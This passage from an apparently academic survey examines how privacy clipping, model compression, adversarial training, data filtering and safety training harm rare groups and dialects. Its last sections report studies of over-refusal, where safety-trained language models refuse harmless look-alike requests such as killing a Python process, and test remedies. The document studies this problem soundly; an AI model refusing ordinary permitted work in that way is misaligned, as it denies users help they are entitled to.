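The floor is another setting to tune, and tuning uses some of the privacy budget. At a total ε of 6.3, including tuning, the method with the floor scored 42% on the worst clothing class, while a method with no bound to tune scored 47%. At a total ε of 11.6, the method with the floor led by 59% to 55%. Fixing the floor at 0.1 avoids the tuning and keeps part of the benefit.

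Zhao and colleagues class DPSGD-Global-Adapt as adaptive clipping without a floor, but they tested a version that clips more aggressively. Their target was for half of all gradients to exceed 2.5 times the bound, whereas Esipova and colleagues aimed for about 10% to exceed their threshold. Even a 10% target doesn't protect a group with 1% of the data, because the threshold can keep falling while all of that group's gradients are above it.

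### Smoother clipping

Ordinary clipping shortens every gradient longer than the bound C to length C. *SoftAdaClip* (Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) replaces this hard limit with a curve to try to preserve the differences between long gradients. It multiplies each gradient g by tanh(C/‖g‖), where tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1, and also adapts the bound. No gradient ends up longer than C, so the privacy guarantee holds.

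The curve preserves differences in gradient length only near the bound, C. If C is 1, gradients of length 1.1 and 1.2 are shortened to 0.79 and 0.82, but gradients of length 20 and 1,000 are shortened to 0.999 and 1.000. In the example batch, smoothing would shorten the minority's gradients of 25 to almost the same length as ordinary clipping does.

At ε = 8, SoftAdaClip narrowed the average gap in loss between demographic groups by 53% compared with DP-SGD when predicting deaths in intensive care, and by 25% when predicting the length of hospital stays from clinical notes. The largest reduction, 87%, was on the Adult income dataset with a clipping bound of 0.01. At that bound, the DP-SGD model had barely learned to identify high earners, and adaptive clipping without smoothing already narrowed the gap by 85%. With a bound of 0.1 on the same network, SoftAdaClip widened the gap by 12%.

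Smoothing with a fixed bound narrowed the gap in only 6 of 13 comparisons, as one would expect if most gradients were much longer than the bound. Smoothing worked better with an adaptive bound, possibly because the bound moves towards the typical gradient length, where the curve has more effect. The combination lowered accuracy by at most one point compared with adaptive clipping alone. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap is due to privacy, because the reported losses are sums over batches and batch sizes differed between the private and non-private runs.

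### Why extra weight for a rare group costs privacy

In ordinary training, developers often help a rare group by giving its examples more weight or drawing them more often. DP-SGD makes both expensive.

Suppose the training program multiplies a group's clipped gradients by 10. Each member can then change the sum by up to 10C instead of C, the clipping limit, so the noise must also grow tenfold to keep the same protection for them. Multiplying before clipping keeps the privacy guarantee, but clipping then removes the extra weight. If C is 1, a minority gradient of length 25 becomes 250 and is then clipped to 1, the same length it would have had without the multiplication.

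Drawing the group's examples more often includes each member in more steps, each of which can leak some information about them. To keep the same ε, the program must clip their contributions more tightly. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues explain that in a very long run the clipping bound has to be inversely proportional to the sampling rate. The group's maximum contribution to an average step is then its number of members times a constant, however often the program draws them. In shorter runs the bound can fall more slowly, so sampling the group more often does raise that maximum.

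An earlier algorithm by Zhou and Bassily, which draws each batch from a single group, shows how much oversampling can hurt accuracy. In a dataset with only 474 examples of the digit 8, a batch of 8s contained all of them, so the privacy benefit of random sampling was roughly a hundred times weaker and the noise had to be much stronger. Accuracy on the worst digit was 1.3%.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues designed an algorithm, adaptive sampling and clipping (ASC), to account for this limit. ASC regularly makes a noisy estimate of each group's loss and gives more weight to groups with high losses. It samples the groups in proportion to their weights and sets each group's clipping bound so that every member has the same privacy guarantee at each step. In the example batch, drawing 50 examples from each group would cut the majority's sum from 49 to 25. In the long-run limit, the minority's sum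 would stay at 2, so the balance would improve only because the majority's sum shrinks.

The next table compares ASC with other methods at ε = 1. The CelebA groups are men and women with and without blond hair, and the task is to predict sex. The bank groups are fraudulent and non-fraudulent cases involving people under and over 50. All averages count each group equally.

| Training | Digits: worst | Digits: average | CelebA: worst | CelebA: average | Bank fraud: worst | Bank fraud: average |
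|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 20.4 | 84.8 | 16.7 | 67.8 | 0.9 | 50.0 |
| Reweighting before clipping | 62.8 | 74.7 | 28.3 | 72.5 | 44.9 | 56.2 |
| ASC | 75.2 | 86.3 | 64.4 | 75.9 | 46.3 | 57.8 |

ASC improved the worst group's accuracy by at least 45 points on every dataset. Reweighting before clipping also helped. Clipping cancels the extra weight, so reweighting probably helped by shrinking the majority's gradients.

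Cairney-Leeming and colleagues report that ASC does not sacrifice average accuracy. But their average counts each group equally, whatever its size, so it can hold steady even when accuracy falls for most people. On the bank data, ASC's accuracy averages 57.8% across the four groups and is 46.3% for the worst, so the two non-fraudulent groups can average at most about 69%. DP-SGD got nearly all of those cases right, because it labelled almost everything as not fraudulent. Fraud is rare, so ASC probably made the model much less accurate overall and produced many false alarms.

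ASC's guarantee also does not hide which group a record belongs to. In all three tests, the groups depend on the label the model predicts, so on the bank data the guarantee does not hide that someone's record has a fraud label.

### Voting without gradient clipping

PATE, in which separate teacher models vote on labels, never clips gradients, but with 50 teachers it was less accurate on rare 8s than on other digits in tests by Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues. The voting creates some of this disparity. If a subpopulation has a single example, at most one of the 50 teachers has trained on it, and the other 49 will outvote that teacher unless they can infer the label from other data. This limit on each example's influence also makes PATE private, because changing one record can change only one teacher's vote. Private training can therefore harm rare groups without gradient clipping, although uneven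 clipping is a major cause of the harm in DP-SGD.

### Looser budgets for small groups

Under DP-SGD, groups with lower model accuracy already tend to have weaker actual privacy, though never weaker than the guarantee. Yu, Kamath and colleagues found a 44.2% difference in average ε between CIFAR-10 classes of the same size, so the difference does not come from rarity.

DPSGD-F can widen this difference. If the clipping bounds are 1 for a well-fitted group and 3 for a rare one, a member of the well-fitted group can change the sum by at most 1, compared with 3 for a member of the rare group. Xu and colleagues present this as stronger privacy for the group that can tolerate it.

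A developer could go further and give a small group a looser privacy budget. In the example batch, raising only the minority's bound to 2 and leaving the noise at 0.8 would double the minority's signal to 5 times the noise. If the noise rose in proportion to the bound, the signal would be no clearer. The majority would keep its protection and nearly all of its accuracy.

A higher ε would weaken privacy for the group's own members by making it easier for an attacker to tell whether their records were in the data. Letting the minority's gradients of 25 through unclipped would leave its members with almost no protection. Small groups may also have the most to fear from exposure. The patients with a stigmatized disease in the example by Tian, Fan and colleagues might want stricter privacy instead.

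### Groups that nobody has named

DPSGD-F, reweighting by group, ASC and a method by Tran and colleagues that adds a fairness constraint all need a group label on every training record. Esipova and colleagues point out that rules may forbid collecting such labels, and that collecting them exposes people to further harm if the data leak. DPSGD-Global-Adapt, SoftAdaClip, PATE and a floor on the clipping bound don't need group labels for training, although Zhao and colleagues chose their floor by accuracy averaged over classes.

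Methods that use labels can correct only the differences that the labels capture. In the Adult data, high-earning women probably lost far more accuracy than women as a whole. If the label is sex, DPSGD-F sets one bound for all women, which depends mostly on the low earners. Methods without labels could help the high earners, but these studies measured the effects of these methods only on named groups and classes.

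Some harm remained even for named groups. In the most successful test of DPSGD-F, accuracy fell 1.5 points more on the 8s than on the 2s, while the best result from Esipova and colleagues still had a difference of 13 points. Ordinary settings can matter as much as the choice of remedy. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, plain DP-SGD with a tuned clipping bound and batches of 12,000 reached 63% accuracy on the worst digit at ε = 1. DPSGD-F reached 59% on 8s at ε = 5.9, but with a smaller network and little tuning.

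Many subpopulations in the long tail have far fewer examples than the rare 8s, and nobody could label them all. Rebalancing the gradients cannot do much for a subpopulation with a single example, because the privacy guarantee itself limits what a model may learn from any one example. To recover the lost accuracy, a developer would need more examples, a looser privacy budget, or a model that has learned the relevant features from other data.

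## Experiments with compression and adversarial training

Developers also limit models for reasons other than privacy, compressing them to run on cheaper hardware and training them to resist deliberately altered inputs. If these limits also hurt rare groups, the harm is not specific to clipping and noise. Feldman and Zhang predicted that compression would cause the same harm, because a smaller model may be less able to memorize unusual examples.

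### What pruned image models get wrong

Pruning zeroes out a model's least important parameters, usually those already closest to zero. Quantization keeps every parameter but stores it with fewer bits, so an 8-bit parameter can take only 256 values. Severe pruning often reduces an image classifier's overall accuracy only slightly.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, examined which groups bear that small loss. They trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA photographs and removed between 30% and 99% of the parameters during training, with 30 networks at each level to reduce the effect of chance differences between runs. Removing 95% of the parameters lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table shows the networks' error rates for four groups, calculated from the published rates and their relative changes.

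| Group | Errors without pruning (%) | Errors at 95% pruning (%) | Increase (points) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 62.7 | 67.9 | 5.3 | 8% |
| Blond women | 19.1 | 26.8 | 7.7 | 40% |
| Other men | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Other women | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 6% |

The 50% rise for men covers only men who are not blond. They make up more than a third of the photographs, and their error rate rose by half a point. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, nevertheless cites the figure as an example of pruning harming underrepresented subgroups. The rare group is blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. Pruning lowered accuracy by fewer points for blond men than for blond women, but accuracy for blond men was lower to begin with. The model lost 14% of its correct answers on blond men and 10% on blond women.

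The results by age are clearer. Errors rose by 2.1 points for older people and 1.1 points for young people, who appear in most of the photographs.

Hooker and colleagues also found 5,057 images on which 95% pruning changed the networks' majority answer. Rare attributes were overrepresented among these images, and the pruned networks got about 46% of them right. Because there were only two possible answers, every changed majority either created an error or corrected one, so many of the changes must have been corrections. This helps explain why overall accuracy barely moved. Quantization to 8 bits changed the majority answer on only about 400 images.

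### How pruning compares with clipping and noise

Two of the researchers who derived the formula for clipping and noise later analysed pruning in a similar way. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, proved that, apart from a small remainder,

excess loss of group a ≤ ‖gₐ‖ × ‖Δ‖ + ½ × λ(Hₐ) × ‖Δ‖²

Here excess loss is the group's loss after pruning minus its loss before, Δ is the change in the parameters from pruning, gₐ is the group's average gradient in the finished model, and λ(Hₐ) is the largest curvature of the group's loss in any direction.

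Pruning changes a model's parameters after training, which can quickly raise the loss of a group with a long gradient. In private training, long gradients matter because clipping shortens them while the model is still learning. Ordinary training settles where the average gradient over all the data is zero. With two groups, their gradients, weighted by group size, must then cancel, so a group with 2% of the data has a gradient 49 times as long as that of the other 98%. If the model fits everyone perfectly, both gradients are zero and the smaller group no longer has this disadvantage.

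The curvature term for pruning is closer to the one for privacy noise, since examples near the decision boundary are vulnerable in both cases. Unlike noise, which pushes the parameters in random directions at every step, pruning permanently removes particular parameters. This reduces the model's capacity and harms a group if predictions for that group depended on the removed parameters.

Tran and colleagues tested this on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. As they pruned more, accuracy stayed level or rose for the group labeled White, which had 42% of the images, but fell sharply for the group labeled Others, which had 7%. The smaller group already had lower accuracy and larger gradients before pruning, so the test does not show whether its accuracy fell because it had fewer images or because its images were harder to classify. How a model is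 trained also matters, as it does with differential privacy. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that longer training gave both higher accuracy and less bias.

Feldman's theorem on limited memorization applies to compression if the compressed model has lost labels it had memorized. Pruned language models reproduce less of their training text. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) found that memorization fell as pruning increased. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reduced memorization by removing redundant attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. Performance on one benchmark largely held up, but it was bound to, because that benchmark had guided the choice of heads. Reciting text is also a narrower ability than getting a rare example right. The link between pruning, memorization and harm to rare groups is plausible, but these experiments measured only parts of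 it.

### Rare words and rare facts in compressed language models

Quantization does more damage to language models when it is severe and the model is small. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters on 429 rare English words. They asked each model to define every word and, separately, to use it in sentences. They then repeated the test on quantized versions with as few as about 2.6 bits per parameter, instead of the usual 16.

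At the lowest precision, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of their correct definitions, but they could mostly still put the words into sentences. One model with about a billion parameters correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song at full precision. After quantization it did not recognize the word, yet it wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe."

To check whether definitions are hard in general, Singh and colleagues also tested 100 common words. Losses were larger for rare words in all eight small models, and the difference was statistically significant in six. Most models above about 3 billion parameters kept their definitions. In one family whose models share a vocabulary, the loss was 67% at 1.5 billion parameters and 4% at 7 billion. This fits the explanation that small models lack the spare capacity that large models have.

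Perplexity did not reliably indicate the damage. It rose by 48% in one model that lost 44% of its definitions, and by 45% in another that lost only 4%.

Compression did less damage, however, to accuracy on obscure subjects than on well-known ones. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They divided the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, into thirds by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. In 104 of 105 combinations of model and setting, the least-known third kept a larger share of its original accuracy than the best-known third. Because it started from lower accuracy, it also lost fewer percentage points. On a second test, the pattern held in 82 of 105 combinations.

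Singh and colleagues see no conflict, because models of that size also kept their rare words. But severe pruning badly damaged the larger models too, and accuracy on obscure facts still fell less, so size cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps a model can guess many of the obscure answers it gets right, for example by inferring a nationality from a name. Feldman's theory predicts little harm in that case. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

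They also found changes that hardly moved the overall score because they offset each other. One 3-bit version of a Llama model preferred stereotypes about 6 points more often in sentences with male pronouns and 4 points less often in those with female pronouns. Singh and colleagues describe a similar finding by Hua and colleagues, who tested 50 quantized models for social bias. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased without changing the total score. The switches were concentrated on questions where the original model was least certain, the borderline cases where curvature would lead us to expect them.

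### Rare languages

Evidence on whether compression harms some languages more than others is mixed, partly because the studies compress models to different degrees. *Towards Inclusive NLP* (2025) found that 4-bit and 8-bit quantization preserved accuracy in Arabic, English and Indic languages, but aggressive pruning did not. Singh and colleagues report that, in work by Marie and Fujita, more aggressive quantization disproportionately harmed translation of low-resource languages (those with little training text). Automatic tests may also understate the harm. Singh and colleagues cite a study by Marchisio and colleagues in which Japanese performance fell 1.7% on automatic tests but 16% in human evaluations.

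Some of the loss comes from how developers compress the model. Many quantization methods use a sample of text to decide which parameters need the most precision, and that sample is often in English. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) compared samples in different languages for a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B. A multilingual sample gave the lowest average perplexity across ten languages. The model had the same number of bits with each sample, so capacity cannot explain the difference. An English sample resembles a clipping bound that follows the majority, because both fit the constraint to the common cases.

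### Training against malicious changes

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing each pixel slightly, in a way that people hardly notice. Adversarial training prepares the model for this. For each training image, the program searches for the small change that raises the model's loss most, and then updates the model on the altered image. Formally, it chooses the model f that minimizes

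the average of max L(f(x + d), y) over all changes d no larger than r

where L is the loss, x the image, y its label and r the largest change allowed to any pixel. The model must therefore give the right answer for the image and for everything within distance r of it. This distance is the margin.

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same network with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are all the same size. The adversarial changes could shift each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The table shows the two classes with the highest errors under ordinary training and the two with the lowest.

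| Class | Accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Accuracy, adversarial training (%) | Loss (points) | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 23.5 | 17.3 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 16.9 | 33.6 |
| Car | 98.2 | 93.9 | 4.3 | 65.7 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 2.9 | 59.2 |

Cats lost the most ordinary accuracy and gained the least protection compared with ordinary training, under which the attack succeeded on every image. Errors roughly tripled for both cats and cars, so the difference between them was smaller in relative terms.

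*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) later reported the same kind of gap across datasets, networks and training schedules, and attributed it partly to classes being confused with one another because they share features. *GF-Score* (2026) cites differences of more than 30 points between classes in accuracy under attack.

### Why a stricter margin hurts hard classes

Xu, Liu and colleagues proved that the harm can occur even when neither class is rare. Their model has two equally common classes with bell-shaped distributions, one more spread out than the other. In a one-dimensional version, the easy class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the hard class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The cutoff with the fewest errors is −0.34, which misclassifies 5% of the easy class and 12% of the hard one.

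If an attacker can move any point by up to 1, the best cutoff is 0.24, the same as if the two means were −1 and 1. Even without an attack, this cutoff misclassifies only 1% of the easy class but 19% of the hard one. Protecting both classes requires space between them, and misclassifying more of the spread-out class creates that space with the fewest total errors.

The classifier in this example is given both distributions exactly, so it has no shortage of data, no limit on memorization and no noise in its training. Feldman's theorem therefore cannot account for the harm. The mechanism also differs from clipping, which caps the influence of difficult examples. Adversarial training makes every example more difficult and leaves its influence uncapped. The theory is incomplete, though, because it predicts that the easy class should improve, and cars and ships did not.

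Experiments on memorization are also evidence against Feldman's explanation. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The adversarially trained networks memorized atypical training images without becoming robust to attacks on similar test images. They fitted over 99% of the unaltered training images, including the atypical ones. By the end of training, they classified about 40% of atypical test images correctly without an attack, but their accuracy on such images under attack stayed near 10% throughout.

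In adversarial training, memorizing atypical images lowered accuracy on typical ones. A network trained without the atypical images classified 92% of typical test images correctly, and 52% under attack. When all the atypical images were included, these figures fell to 85% and 44%, even though the network had more data. One atypical image shows an unusual plate that looks like an apple, and a network that learns to label everything near it "plate" will misclassify some apples. Under ordinary training, memorizing atypical images did not reduce accuracy on typical ones.

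The gap between classes can shrink with little increase in average error. In 2020, Xu, Liu and colleagues raised the training weight of classes that were doing poorly. On CIFAR-10, error on the worst class fell from 33.8% to 22.5%, while average error rose by half a percentage point. On photographs of house numbers, both errors fell. Extra weight worked better here than in private training, where it weakens privacy or clipping removes its effect. It improved accuracy under attack less, and that accuracy rose most when they also gave weak classes a wider margin during training. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several later methods that also adjust weights or margins by class.

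### A constraint that helped the worst group

Whether a constraint harms a rare group can depend on the rest of the training objective. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary training, which minimizes average loss, with training that minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss. They tested each method with a standard penalty on large parameters and with a much stronger one.

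The Waterbirds dataset has 4,795 training photographs, but only 56 show waterbirds against land. The smallest group in the other dataset, CelebA, is 1,387 blond men among 162,770 photographs. The table gives test accuracy.

| Training goal | Penalty | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
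| Average loss | Strong | 95.7 | 21.3 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| Worst-group loss | Standard | 97.4 | 76.9 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Worst-group loss | Strong | 96.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 | 86.7 |

The strong penalty lowered the worst group's accuracy under ordinary training, even though average accuracy rose on CelebA. Under worst-group training, the same penalty more than doubled the worst group's accuracy on CelebA and lowered average accuracy by about one point.

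With the standard penalty, the networks fitted almost every training example, so no group had any training loss left for the worst-group goal to reduce. The strong penalty made a perfect fit impossible, so the training goal determined which examples went unfitted. On CelebA with the strong penalty, the worst group's training accuracy was 40% when the networks were trained to minimize average loss and 93% when they were trained to minimize worst-group loss.

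Stopping training early had a similar effect on both image datasets. It also helped on a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, where a stronger penalty did not help.

These results do not contradict Feldman's theorem. A waterbird on land shares most of its features with waterbirds on water, so a network can classify it without memorizing the picture. The shortage of examples still mattered. With worst-group training and the strong penalty, accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from training to test images by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest.

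## Evidence from safety training of language models

Developers also constrain language models to prevent harmful behaviour. They filter the training text, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and use other models to steer or check its output. These methods all depend on distinguishing harmful text from harmless text, and mistakes may be concentrated in unusual language. Some studies have measured this for particular dialects and social groups, but many report only averages.

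### Detoxification and dialect

Detoxification makes a model less likely to produce insults, slurs and threats. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four methods on GPT-2 in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. The first continued the model's training on non-toxic comments. Two others used a second model to steer its choice of words, and the last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic one.

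They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets. With PPLM, one of the steering methods, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The geometric mean probability that the model assigned to the actual next word therefore fell by about 52% and 77% respectively.

Stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity on pairs of tweets with the same meaning was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-aligned English. At the strongest setting of one steering method, it was almost 400 times as high for African-American English. Few developers would use a setting that extreme, but Xu, Pathak and colleagues report the same trend for the other techniques. Crowdworkers also rated the detoxified models' continuations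 worse when the prompt was in African-American English, especially at staying on topic.

The researchers attribute the harm to biased toxicity labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Toxic comments often target minorities, so words for minority identities appear in many toxic examples. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity. More training text with the same wrong labels would not fix this, so the cause differs from that in differentially private training, where the scarcity of examples matters.

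This study measured the affected groups directly, which few later studies do. But GPT-2 is an old model, and only one of the four methods trained it further. The 2.1-fold and 4.3-fold figures come from steering a model without changing its parameters, so they are weak evidence about what safety training makes a model forget.

### Newer safety classifiers

Recent classifiers may have a similar bias. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters for training text and three guardrails, models that check prompts and outputs while a chatbot is in use. The table shows how often one word list and the three guardrails flagged web sentences mentioning each group.

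| System | Cisgender people (%) | Transgender people (%) | Men (%) | Women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

These rates are high because the comparison covers only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they do not measure how often the systems flag ordinary mentions of each group. The comparison also did not adjust for differences in content. For example, some sentences were advertisements for sex work, which may mention women more often than men. A fairer test would change only the identity word in otherwise identical sentences.

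In the most extreme result, Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. This result has the same weakness. The analysis included any region with at least 50 sentences, so a few repetitive web pages could have produced a rate that high.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so this figure probably overstates the error rate for all flagged text. The study did not train a model without the flagged text to find out what the model would lose.

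### Word lists and the text they remove

The makers of C4, a large 2020 collection of web text for training language models, used the Shutterstock list to discard every page that contained a listed word. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that only about 31% of the discarded documents fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law and politics. In a sample of 50 documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual.

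The list removed 42% of the documents classified as African-American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports that applying the word list to C4 reduces the number of documents classified as African-American English from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, while the collection as a whole shrinks by about 8%. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and found that most were more likely to keep White-aligned English than African-American English.

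However, the dialect classifier often makes mistakes. Native speakers of African-American English found features of the dialect in only 45% of the documents it scored at 50–60% probability, and in only 23% of those it scored at 90% or more. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms or artists' names. Some of the text that the word list removed was therefore not in the dialect. The remaining text is also a poor sample of everyday speech, because some of it is song lyrics or company posts.

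Neither study trained models with and without the word list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* predicts that models will do poorly on text by and about minorities, which is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. Even after filtering, C4 had hundreds of thousands of documents classified as African-American English, far more than the few hundred examples of the rare digits and faces in the privacy experiments.

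According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers filter with simple rules that remove a small amount of text, such as text from certain web addresses or text with explicit profanity. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports and identified eight strategies for removing harmful text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual and other "not safe for work" content and scrubbing sensitive personal data. It leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Developers seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to check what such filters discard.

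### Removing one kind of knowledge

A filter can also target a dangerous subject instead of offensive words. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list. This removed 8.4% of the main training documents and 9.4% of those in a final stage with more scientific text. A less strict version sent the documents flagged in the final stage to a classifier, which kept nearly half of them.

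The filtered models had much less knowledge of the target subject, and further training on 300 million tokens of related text did not fully restore it. O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models on common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology, and saw no loss of these unrelated abilities.

This is good evidence that a targeted filter need not weaken a model overall. But all of these tests report averages, and the finding of no loss applies to subjects other than biology. The researchers tested high-school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with the target. One would expect the filter to impair answers to harmless questions about topics such as rare infections, since the word list discarded many documents that the classifier rated acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text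 may have unpredictable effects that standard benchmarks miss.

A filter can be more selective if it removes words instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering single tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, but reduced other abilities less. The effect grew with model size, and for the largest models the loss of medical ability was equivalent to training with 7,000 times less computing power. Larger models did not make up for the missing text, whereas in the quantization experiments they kept rare words better than small ones. These results compare broad fields of knowledge, not rare topics within them.

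Filtering training data works less well for preventing bad behaviour than for removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on text without toxic content were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered text, even after safety training. They suggest that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. Toxicity does not require such precise knowledge, and a model may need some exposure to it to recognize and avoid it.

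### Why models refuse harmless requests

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests. This often causes over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a programmer who asks how to "kill a Python process" wants to stop a program, but the wording resembles a request about killing an animal.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain over-refusal through gradients. Suppose the training program teaches the model to refuse a harmful prompt x. The same step also changes the probability that the model refuses another prompt x′, roughly according to

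change in probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

where K measures how much the gradients of the model's outputs for the two prompts overlap. If they overlap strongly, the step that teaches the model to refuse x also teaches it to refuse x′. The formula applies to the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the rest is a refusal.

Lu and colleagues measured K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The overlap between harmful prompts and look-alikes stayed high throughout safety training. After this training, over 90% of the responses to harmful prompts from the two larger models they tested were safe, but these models also refused more than 20% of the look-alikes. Even for an ordinary question about how hurricanes form, the probability of a refusal rose to about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

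In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced refusals to particular wording. When a model is trained to refuse a request for help making a fake testimonial video, it also learns to refuse the harmless phrases in that request, such as "can you help me" and "create a video". To test this, Xue and colleagues had another model remove the harmful intent from each training request and leave the rest mostly unchanged.

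Before safety training, the tested version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After training only on refusals, it refused all of them. When training also included harmless examples, weighted four times as heavily as the harmful ones, it still refused 71%. That rate fell to 45% for requests rewritten to keep only the general idea of the original. The explanation predicts this drop in refusals as the wording moves further from the harmful examples.

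Adding more safety examples can make over-refusal worse. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. With 250 well-chosen examples, the average harm score fell from 2.37 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 4. With 1,000, it fell only slightly more, to 0.53, while refusals of harmless but sensitive questions kept rising. In a smaller test with 50 safety examples, average helpfulness on ordinary instructions stayed the same. Ordinary instructions seldom resemble harmful ones, so this average can easily fail to reflect over-refusal.

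### Remedies for over-refusal

Lu and colleagues added a stage before safety training that pushes the model's representations of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes apart in a middle layer and leaves the later layers unchanged. The gradients from the two kinds of prompt then overlap less, so learning to refuse harmful prompts has less effect on the look-alikes. The table shows how many of the 1,319 look-alikes in OR-Bench the models answered, and how many of their responses to harmful prompts were safe.

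| Model | Look-alikes answered: safety training alone (%) | With look-alikes added to safety training (%) | With separate stage (%) | Safe responses: safety training alone (%) | With separate stage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72 | 69 | 83 | 72 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34 | 53 | 71 | 95 | 94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59 | 59 | 85 | 93 | 91 |

The separate stage helped all three models, while adding look-alikes to the safety training helped only one. Both methods used the same 250 look-alikes, so training on these prompts cannot by itself explain the whole improvement. This supports the view that overlapping gradients cause much of the over-refusal.

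Xue and colleagues instead changed the harmless examples in safety training. They made 248 examples by pairing their cleaned-up requests with helpful answers, and compared them with about 22,000 generic instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The next table gives results for a version of Llama 3 that had stopped refusing most harmful requests before the experiment.

| Requests refused | Before safety training (%) | With generic examples (%) | With matched examples (%) |
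|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| School mathematics | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Database questions | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Difficult look-alikes | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests | 14.3 | 98.6 | 92.1 |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal but led to a few more answers to harmful requests. Refusals of harmless requests stayed above their original level on every test in the table.

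Xue and colleagues suggest that the model treats normal database terms such as "drop" and "execute" as signs of danger. That can't explain why it refused school mathematics. Perhaps the generic examples differed so much from the harmful ones in style that the model could separate them by style alone, and it grouped mathematics questions with the harmful ones. Matched examples would prevent this because they differ from the harmful requests mainly in intent.

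These studies of over-refusal tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which are rare in normal use. They also covered two specialist fields, mathematics and databases, but none compared refusals by the user's dialect, language or identity. People who write in a dialect that toxicity classifiers misjudge might get more refusals. Researchers could check this by translating the same harmless requests into different dialects.

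### Reasoning and knowledge after safety training

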